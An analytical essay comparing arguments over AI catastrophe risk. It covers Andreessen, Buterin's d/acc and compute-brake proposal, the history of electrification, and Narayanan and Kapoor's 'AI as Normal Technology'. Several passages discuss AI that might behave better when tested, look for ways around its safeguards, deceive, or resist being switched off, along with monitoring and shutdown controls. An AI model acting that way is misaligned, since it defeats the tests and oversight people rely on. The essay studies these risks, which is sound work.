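Suppose people raise the alarm about 95% of harmless technologies and 100% of catastrophic ones. These numbers are invented but close to what Andreessen describes. Suppose also that 1% of technologies are catastrophic. Of 2,000 technologies, 20 would then be catastrophic and 1,980 harmless.

People would sound the alarm about all 20 catastrophic technologies and 1,881 of the harmless ones. An alarm about a new technology would therefore raise the estimated chance that it is catastrophic only slightly, from 1% to 1.05% (20 in 1,901), so neither doomers nor skeptics can cite the alarm as proof of their view. An alarm would be reassuring only if people raised it about a larger share of harmless technologies than of catastrophic ones, and nobody has suggested that they do.

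The answer is low because the calculation started from 1%. That low starting figure is the strength of the historical argument, which holds that most technologies are safe, so a new one probably is too. The argument works only if AI belongs in the same group as radio and cars, and Buterin thinks it doesn't. He describes AI as a new type of mind that could overtake human intelligence, and he would compare it with a much smaller group of events, such as humans surpassing other apes. But that group is too small to provide a reliable percentage, and a skeptic may reply that putting AI in it assumes what Buterin has to prove.

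It also matters who raises the alarm. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 technologies are catastrophic, and that inventors warn of extinction for half of those and for 5% of the harmless ones. They would warn about 10 catastrophic technologies and 99 harmless ones, so a warning from them would raise the risk from 1% to about 9%. Nobody knows the true figures, but it is hard to think of an inventor of the radio or the light bulb who warned that it might kill everyone. Andreessen answers that AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important, and that people should judge them by what they do, not what they say. That is a reasonable test for someone who warns about AI while building it as fast as possible. But Geoffrey Hinton passes it, because he left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the danger freely.

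### The cost of delay

"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," writes Andreessen in the manifesto. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, if no one had stopped it from existing, "a form of murder". The argument has these steps:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, for instance from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. Slowing AI postpones the day when it starts to do so.
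3. Some people will die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived.
4. So slowing AI costs lives, and it is wrong to do it.

In the manifesto, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, the public would bear nearly all of the loss from a delay, and investors like him would bear very little.

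Calling delay "murder" adds nothing to the argument. Most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to hurry a cure, and if such delay counted as murder, so would haste that got people killed. The rest of the argument deserves to be taken seriously. Buterin, who is far more worried about AI than Andreessen, makes a similar complaint about regulators who were slow to approve malaria vaccines and COVID-19 tests.

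The argument depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a year's delay would lead to 3 million deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. On average, the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 3 million divided by 8.2 billion, which is about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,700. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% would only have to believe that the extra year brings it down to 9.96%. Even if AI could prevent every death in the world, roughly 60 million a year, the break-even point would be only about 0.7 percentage points.

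But a delay can't remove more risk than there was to begin with. On Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, removing all the risk would save 820 lives on average, far fewer than the 3 million lost to a year's delay. On these numbers, anyone who puts the total risk below 1 in 2,700 should oppose a year's delay, even if it would remove all the risk. The argument about deaths from delay is therefore decisive for people who already think catastrophe is nearly impossible. It has much less force against someone who puts the risk at several per cent, so it can't settle the disagreement between them.

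The calculation leaves out future generations. Including them would lower the break-even point much further, because extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later.

Optimists can reasonably reply that nobody can measure a change of 0.04 percentage points. Joseph Carlsmith's own estimate rose by more than 100 times that amount within a year. If a reduction in risk too small to measure justifies a delay, the same calculation could justify delaying almost anything. Andreessen similarly objects to the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire, and he blames it for holding back nuclear power. Alexander, from the other side, admits that reasoning from small chances of enormous disasters eventually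 becomes absurd, and that nobody has a good theory of where this begins.

Delay could also make things worse. In the June essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk, because he expects the Chinese government to use AI to control its population and then to export that system. He is talking about authoritarian rule rather than extinction, but a skeptic can add that a pause in the United States might raise the chance of catastrophe if it gave the lead to a less careful developer. A rise of 0.04 percentage points in that chance would double the harm from the delay.

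These answers don't fully support Andreessen's argument. A person who puts the risk at 10% is not relying on a remote possibility, and an effect can be large even when it's hard to measure. If a year of safety research cut that risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, compared with 3 million lost. Whether a year would achieve that much depends on what researchers did with it and whether rival countries joined in. Andreessen's "any deceleration" covers everything from a month of extra testing to a permanent ban, and an argument that condemns both equally is probably incomplete.

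He also seems inconsistent about whether AI can be slowed. The June essay calls a ban "futile", since AI is only mathematics and code and will be everywhere, like air. He thinks enforcing a ban would take a world government and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. But if a slowdown were futile, it would cause few deaths. His claims that slowing AI is futile and that it would be deadly are compatible if rules could slow American companies but not Chinese ones, which is probably what he believes.

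### Buterin's reply

Buterin's essay, "My techno-optimism", appeared about a month after the manifesto, and he agrees with much of it. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the two world wars look small next to the gains from food, sanitation and medicine. He is also uneasy about calls to slow progress down. But he disagrees with Andreessen that markets will pick the right technologies by themselves. He thinks some inventions make the world safer much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically favour those inventions.

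Vitalik Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, a play on e/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two outbreaks. This time buildings filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus from a single breath, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow basic precautions, and the disease is gone within two months, without bans or the need to trust a government to be wise.

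Andreessen also wants more defence, and suggests using AI against hackers, terrorists and biological weapons. He thinks existing laws cover the crimes that people might commit with AI, and that the police should prevent those crimes when they can and prosecute them when they can't. This is sensible for bank fraud, but prosecution is no use after an attack that kills most of the population. The worst crimes have to be prevented, and that depends heavily on whether the defensive tools arrive before the offensive ones. Andreessen would accelerate both and trust the defenders to keep up, while Buterin would give the defenders a head start.

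People who wanted to speed AI up and people who were frightened of it both praised Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed him. Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes both shared it approvingly. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that it combined many ideas that people often think are in tension. It helped that Buterin had not yet asked either group to give anything up.

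The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that building good defences might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it could be only about six years away. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and someone would have to slow down the dangerous ones. He conceded in *d/acc* that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

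He first proposes legal liability for the harm an AI system does, mainly for its users but with some responsibility for the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would also consider making companies liable if an AI hacks into their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners of data centres and laboratories a reason to improve security.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. One method would be to put a special chip in industrial AI hardware that would let the hardware keep running only with weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The approvals would work for every machine or for none, so no country could exempt its own. Ordinary laptops would be unaffected. This partly answers Andreessen's point about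 black helicopters, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than code.

The proposal has difficulties. Governments usually exempt their armed forces from such rules, and Buterin himself thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. The international bodies would also have to recognise the danger in time and agree on it.

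A deeper objection to d/acc as a whole is that AI may favour attack, in which case defenders would need more than a head start. Training an AI to manipulate people is fairly straightforward, since a developer can measure whether the person gave in. It is harder to train one to protect people from manipulation, because the AI would have to tell a bad argument from a good one.

Still, optimism about technology doesn't by itself imply that nobody should ever slow AI down. Someone who began with Andreessen's optimism and shares his dislike of central control ended up designing an emergency brake for AI.

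### What Andreessen has argued since

Andreessen has not withdrawn either essay. In July 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz turned to politics in *The Little Tech Agenda*, calling bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). On 1 January 2026 their firm, a16z, reissued an October 2023 conversation about the manifesto as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). In June 2026 the firm published another discussion, in which Andreessen described technological progress as one of humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems.

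He has added an economic argument to the one about saving lives. In a January 2026 interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky (*Marc Andreessen*, 2026), he said that technology had changed very slowly for 50 years while population growth declined. He thinks that without AI, people would now be panicking about the economy. He expects AI and robots to arrive just as they become necessary, and the remaining human workers to be more valuable as a result. If he is right, the harm from delay goes well beyond the deaths that AI could prevent.

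His view of how fast things will change is harder to reconcile with the essays. In 2023 he mocked people who said "this time is different" about automation and jobs. By April 2026 he was using the phrase himself, in Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), to argue that AI was not another round of hype. He meant that the technology now works, not that it will cause mass unemployment. Even so, old panics over radio are a weaker guide to AI the more it differs from earlier technology.

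In the same interview he said that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people in it, according to Latent Space. This is more cautious than the manifesto, where he predicted an "intelligence takeoff", and it weakens the case against delay. If hospitals, courts and companies will take many years to adopt AI whatever its developers do, then a one-year pause in building more powerful models would cause fewer deaths than the manifesto implies.

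## Electrification as a precedent

Electricity is a standard example among economists of a technology that took decades to spread. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that reaches across the whole economy and prompts many further inventions. American factories got their first electric motors in the early 1880s but did not get most of their power from them until about 1920. Skeptics also like the example because electricity frightened people and killed some of them, and then became so ordinary that hardly anyone thinks about it.

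### Who makes the comparison

Andrew Ng made the comparison famous with the slogan "AI is the new electricity". In a 2017 talk, he compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars and said he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. So he expected AI to have an effect like electricity's, but much sooner.

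Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, went further at Davos in January 2018, when he called AI "something more profound than electricity or fire", as reported in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). That month he also used fire to argue for caution, in a comparison that Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) summed up as "useful but dangerous". Fortune (2023) noted that he was still repeating the comparison five years later and had added that AI would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before". If he is right, the precedent of electricity offers little reassurance, because a more profound technology could also do more harm.

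Politicians and other company leaders have adopted the comparison. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in October 2023 that AI would bring changes as far-reaching as those brought by electricity. In the same speech he warned that, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that fill AI data centres, said in 2025 that AI was becoming infrastructure, like electricity, and would need its own factories, by which he meant those data centres.

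On its own, the comparison implies only that AI will matter a great deal. People then draw at least four conclusions from it:

1. Electricity spread slowly, so AI will too, and there will be time to deal with any dangers.
2. Electricity did enormous good, so nobody should obstruct AI.
3. People exaggerated the dangers of electricity, so they are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI.
4. Electricity became safe because people regulated it, so they should regulate AI.

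The first three appeal to skeptics, while the last appeals mostly to people who want more safety rules. All four rest on claims about what happened between about 1880 and 1930.

### How electricity spread

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. At the end of the decade, electric motors still made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Only about 3% of homes had electric light by 1900.

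The delay had a lot to do with how factories worked. In a typical factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires*, by the energy researcher Warren Devine (1983), describes how this system constrained factories. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

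At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone. In the 1890s some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could shut down while the others kept working. A few went further and put a motor on every machine to get rid of the shafts. Most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines, because it often took five to seven times as much motor capacity.

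Manufacturers were thinking mainly about the cost of power, but fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so even a large saving on coal hardly mattered. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, overhead cranes could move freely, and roofs could be lighter. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

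People who followed factory electrification knew about its benefits by 1901, but electric motors did not provide about 78% of the power that drove factory machinery until 1929. Paul David explained the gap in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which the economic writer James Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. It did not pay to tear down a "still serviceable" factory just because a better design existed, so owners mostly waited until they needed a new building. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details for each industry and place, and few knew how. Some owners never made the change, and a factory in Maine was still making shoes with an electric motor and the old system of shafts in 1962.

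For about three decades before the 1920s, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 this ratio rose by 76%, according to figures that David and Wright (1999) discuss in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. At 1% a year, the same gain would have taken more than half a century. Nearly every kind of manufacturing improved, as one would expect if the cause was something they all used.

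Electricity was not the only cause of America's productivity gains. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had good reason to reorganise work and keep reliable staff. Power from large central stations had also become much cheaper. Britain electrified later but faster. A latecomer can copy what works and avoid earlier mistakes. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as much as American ones did, but Britain's productivity gains were much smaller, partly because it trained its workers less well for the new factories.

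David told this story to explain why productivity growth was poor in the late 1980s even though computers were all over American offices. He suggested that it was too early to be disappointed. The growth of computers closely resembled that of electric motors. Between 1899 and 1914, the power of the motors that drove factory machines grew 26.2% a year relative to all mechanical power in factories. Between 1979 and 1997, the contribution of computers grew 26.4% a year relative to that of all business equipment.

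David thought those two numbers were more likely to be a coincidence than a law of nature. He wrote that there was "nothing foreordained" about how a general-purpose technology spreads, because the path depends on business decisions, public policy and what people expect to happen. Productivity growth did pick up in the later 1990s, which made him look prescient, but it faded about a decade later. His history is good evidence that a powerful technology can take 40 years to pay off, but it doesn't show that AI will take that long, and he would have objected to using it that way.

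### The wires over New York

Electricity began killing people long before it transformed factories. By the late 1880s, arc lamps lit New York's main streets. They ran on high-voltage alternating current, through wires that the companies maintained badly and strung overhead among telegraph, telephone and burglar alarm wires. On 11 October 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire while working above a lunchtime crowd, which watched his body hang there burning. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, and three days later more than 1,000 of them went dark, as the historian Jill Jonnes (2004) recounts in *New York City's First Blackout*.

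Feeks's death was one of several. Harold Brown's *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* lists people killed by electric wires that year. Many of them worked on the wires, but the list also includes a New York fruit seller and a clerk who died on a pavement in Houston, so ordinary people had reason to be afraid.

Brown was not a neutral witness, though. He wanted to limit alternating current to 300 volts, which would have made it nearly useless for carrying power over a distance. Edison's company, which sold direct current, helped him and appears to have paid for some of his pamphlets. In 1888 he claimed that the alternating-current systems of Westinghouse, Edison's rival, had caused 30 deaths, but a trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two to Westinghouse. The danger was real even though Edison's company helped exaggerate it, so anyone who dismissed it because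 of who backed the warnings would have been wrong.

New Yorkers were terrified of electricity, but most of them kept using it. John Sullivan's *Fearing electricity* (1995) describes a public that wanted the new inventions but worried that it had no control over their pace or direction. The city had failed to get the wires underground, which made the fear worse. A few days after Feeks died, the president of the Board of Health concluded that the city should limit the strength of the current by law and inspect the equipment thoroughly, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*. Edison, whose business stood to benefit, had recommended the same thing.

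Insurance companies did much of the work of making electricity safer. In 1892 they considered refusing to cover the world's fair in Chicago, where builders had run miles of untested wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. They sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston who had tried and failed to persuade his employer to test electrical products before they went on sale. Merrill followed the fire patrols round the site and checked the wiring, and the insurers issued the policies, at least partly because of his inspections. This account comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), a company history that is naturally generous to Merrill, the company's founder. The fair had some small electrical fires but no major ones, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

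Manufacturers at the fair then asked Merrill how to show that their products were safe. With money from insurers and some of those manufacturers, he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station, in a room that also served as a hayloft. He had $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, as Terrence Brady writes in *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, which now tests products worldwide.

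According to PASS National, more than five national standards covered the safe use of electricity by the end of the nineteenth century, which caused serious problems for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and customers. A joint conference of the interested groups agreed on a single standard, and the first National Electrical Code came out in 1897, eight years after Feeks's death.

### Testing the four conclusions

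It helps to put the spread of electricity next to the history of its safety:

| Year | Electric share of US factory power | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | Overhead wires had killed people in New York and other cities |
| 1899 | under 5% | The US had a testing laboratory and a national electrical code |
| 1909 | 25% | Some factories had replaced long shafts with groups of machines |
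| 1919 | just over 50% | Large power stations had begun to supply cheaper electricity |
| 1929 | about 78% | Manufacturing productivity had risen by 76% in ten years |

The table is evidence against the idea that slow spread leaves plenty of time. Electricity was already killing people when electric motors drove less than one machine in a hundred, about 30 years before the big productivity gains. A few powerful and badly maintained systems were enough to do the damage. The argument for AI catastrophe is also about what a small number of very capable systems might do, and that might not depend on every hospital and law firm using them.

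Skeptics can reasonably reply that slow adoption would limit the harm AI could do, at least at first, because a system that nobody has connected to banks, power stations or weapons has fewer ways to cause damage. It would also give workers longer to adjust, which matters a great deal if the worry is unemployment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a broader theory on this kind of delay. But the history of electricity gives little reason to think that the dangers will take as long to arrive as the benefits.

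Electricity did enormous good, and a bad rule, such as Brown's limit of 300 volts, could have got in the way. Bills to restrict alternating current came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia. Someone who opposes a particular AI law as useless or self-serving can fairly cite this history. Electricity is a weaker argument against safety rules in general, because nearly all of the growth in factories came after the electrical code. Nobody can prove that the code helped, but it didn't stop electricity from spreading. At the Chicago fair, inspection was part of the reason insurers agreed to cover the buildings.

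Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) treats the New York panic as a case of technophobia, alongside a story of Italian villagers who blamed telegraph wires for a drought. The villagers were wrong, but the New Yorkers were right that the wires above them could kill, even if some overestimated the chance. Listing both as silly fears is misleading, and the wider record of failed alarms has the same problem. The New York panic is also hardly evidence either way about AI catastrophe, since it was about electric shocks and not human extinction.

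The history best supports the conclusion that people made electricity safer by testing it and setting rules. But materials and designs were improving anyway, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the rules. Private insurers, who had no special wish to hold the industry back, did much of the testing and rule-setting, which should appeal to skeptics who distrust governments.

Insurers could manage the risks of electrification because electrical accidents were frequent and fairly small. If one building in 1,000 burns down each year, an insurer can work out what to charge, see which kinds of wiring cause the fires and pay the victims out of everyone else's premiums. None of this works for an event that has never happened and that would leave nobody to pay. Vitalik Buterin's proposal to make AI companies legally liable has the same limitation.

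### Where the comparison breaks down

Electricity has no goals, so although it can kill a person, it will not look for a way around the insulation. A fuse that works on Monday will work on Tuesday under the same conditions, and a switch in Merrill's laboratory could not behave better because it was being tested. According to the argument for catastrophe, a sufficiently capable AI might look for ways around its safeguards and behave better during tests, so a good laboratory result would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

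Skeptics may be right that AI won't have goals of that kind either, but the comparison with electricity can't show it. The comparison seems natural to people who already think of AI as a passive tool, but it leaves out the main concern of those who think of AI as an agent.

Electricity powered better workshops and laboratories, but it did not improve itself, and people still had to invent each new motor. In David's account, factories had to wait for enough architects and engineers who understood the new way of building. Electricity could not train them, but AI may be able to supply some of the expertise needed to install AI or design its successors. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than electricity had, although factory owners will still want to use buildings they have just paid for.

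Power companies also had to build stations and run cables to every customer, whereas an AI company can reach anyone who has a phone or a computer. This removes one cause of the long delay, but probably not the most important one. Factories that already had electric power still took decades to make good use of it, because the owners had to change the buildings and reorganize the work. An office can similarly get a chatbot in an afternoon without changing how its staff work.

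Most electrical accidents were local. A bad wire killed the person who touched it or burned down a building, and everyone else could learn from the investigation. As power companies joined their networks, failures became larger, and in August 2003 a single blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in North America. Even then, power was restored within days. Copies of the same AI system can run in thousands of places, so a fault could appear in all of them at the same time. Ordinary software already raises this concern, but such a fault threatens catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it.

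### Choosing a different precedent

Nuclear power suggests a very different lesson. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now. Accelerationists argue that fear and regulation held back a useful technology, and burning coal instead has indeed killed a great many people. More worried observers point out that an accident like the one at Chernobyl in 1986 can spread contamination across borders, and that governments have kept track of nuclear material because it is scarce and hard to make. Specialised AI chips are also somewhat scarce and hard to make, but anyone can copy a finished AI model.

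Aviation is a more encouraging case. Governments require tests before an aircraft can carry passengers, and investigators try to find the cause of every serious crash. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell roughly fortyfold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, while air travel grew enormously. This record makes it hard to argue that strict safety rules must ruin an industry. But much of the knowledge behind the improvement came from crashes, so aviation is no better a guide than electricity to a danger that allows no second attempt.

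The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, "AI is Like…", and argued that they affect policy at several stages, from what researchers study to how judges rule. A lawmaker who thinks of AI as electricity may ask how to get it to everyone, while one who thinks of it as a nuclear reactor may ask who should have a licence. Either could decide on a policy without noticing that the comparison had influenced the choice.

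A more careful approach is to borrow one mechanism at a time and check that AI shares it. Factories adopted electric motors slowly because their old buildings still worked, and this comparison is useful because many firms that adopt AI will also have old habits and systems that still work. Merrill could make wiring safer because it failed often, in small ways, and for reasons he could test. His methods should also help with AI that invents a court case or deletes a customer's files, which fails in much the same way. Wiring, aircraft and reactors offer no example to learn from for an AI that resists being switched off.

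## "AI as Normal Technology" and the speed of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, most fully in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. On 14 April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

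"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" even for transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. It objects to treating AI as a new species that will decide its own future. It describes today's AI as a tool, predicts that AI will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and says people should treat it as one and keep control of it. It argues that this requires no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". The paper presents its forecast as the median outcome and does not assign it a probability.

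### From the laboratory to the workplace

The prediction of slow change rests on a distinction between three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion spreads those products through society, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. Invention can progress very fast without speeding up diffusion.

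In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan later divided diffusion into early adoption, when people try the products, and adaptation, when they reorganise their work around them. He thinks adaptation will take decades, as it did with electric motors, and that it has not really started, even in software engineering, where people took up AI early.

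Diffusion is especially slow where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped collect about 50 examples of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of it relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It also used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a clue, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already spotted.

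AI also learns more slowly when its mistakes in practice can cause harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be reasonably safe. In many other jobs, nobody has written down the knowledge an AI would need.

Even where little can go wrong, the number of people who use AI can overstate how much they use it. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Test scores can also mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and the hardest parts of a lawyer's job are also the hardest to test.

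This is good evidence about how cautious organisations behave, but less so for careless ones. Many of the limits also exist only because regulators and courts enforce them, so the prediction of slow change depends partly on people following the paper's recommendations.

### Capability and power

People who worry about superintelligence often picture intelligence as a scale, with animals near the bottom, humans above them and future AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think this picture is confused. They prefer to talk about capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Humans today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI working alone with people who also have AI.

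"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI working alone will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It argues that humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks, unlike in chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to a computer. Much of the paper's argument depends on whether most other tasks are more like these two or more like chess.

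Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But for this to end in catastrophe, capable systems would have to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody could keep it from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, or giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be the main defence, so they focus mostly on keeping power away from AI.

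A company can control an AI agent in many ways, such as giving it access only to the files it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it for odd behaviour and stopping it automatically if it crosses a set limit. None of these methods requires a person to approve every decision, which "AI as Normal Technology" argues would reduce that person to a rubber stamp. The paper predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it did it.

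Companies have some reason to control AI well without being forced, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But AI could instead follow the path of social media, which "AI as Normal Technology" gives as a counterexample. Social media companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because it was hard to prove that their products had caused any particular harm.

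"AI as Normal Technology" also responds to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to do so. It argues that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot told to get paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a convincing answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well in small jobs because people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem", and one that AI will help to solve. They may be right, but products sometimes go on sale before such problems are solved.

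"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled the question. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and it can deserve attention before the uncertainty is resolved, as the asteroid did.

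### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies are meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Governments could require a licence to build it, restrict exports of the chips it runs on, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most such policies. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. They also argue that if it succeeded, a few companies would have too much power, and a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it.

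"AI as Normal Technology" instead proposes resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. Against fraudulent emails, for example, it recommends relying mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive message can't distinguish marketing from fraud. These defenses also stop fraud by humans. The paper also recommends early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more research on risks and support for a free press.

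Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, develops the case further. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear bombs, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather put effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids from hackers, and into screening orders for synthetic biology. Their main precedent is software that searches for security flaws, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. It was freely available, yet defenders gained more from it than attackers did. They admit that the early years of the internet were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

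Vitalik Buterin makes a similar case for defensive technology, but he also wants the ability to cut the world's computing power in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach includes no such measure. A delay of a few months could also be useful if defenders spent it fixing their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help in this way.

A greater difficulty is that resilience is little use against a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some of its proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Open release also seems to fail the paper's test that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if the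 assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong.

Governments have done little to build resilience. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this to the number of agencies and legislators who would have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments will build resilience in time.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

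Two weeks before the essay appeared, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). AI advances this fast because it takes over the work of improving AI. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

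"AI 2027" took its title from a year earlier than its authors' own central estimates. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI" was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both said 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033. They gave these dates in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk magazine. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply.

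The two groups listed 11 points of agreement, including that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted independent audits of AI companies and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

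Above all, the two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. "AI 2027" predicts that this will probably happen within a decade, once AI can automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer, because AI will need to learn from experience in the real world, which can't be rushed. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

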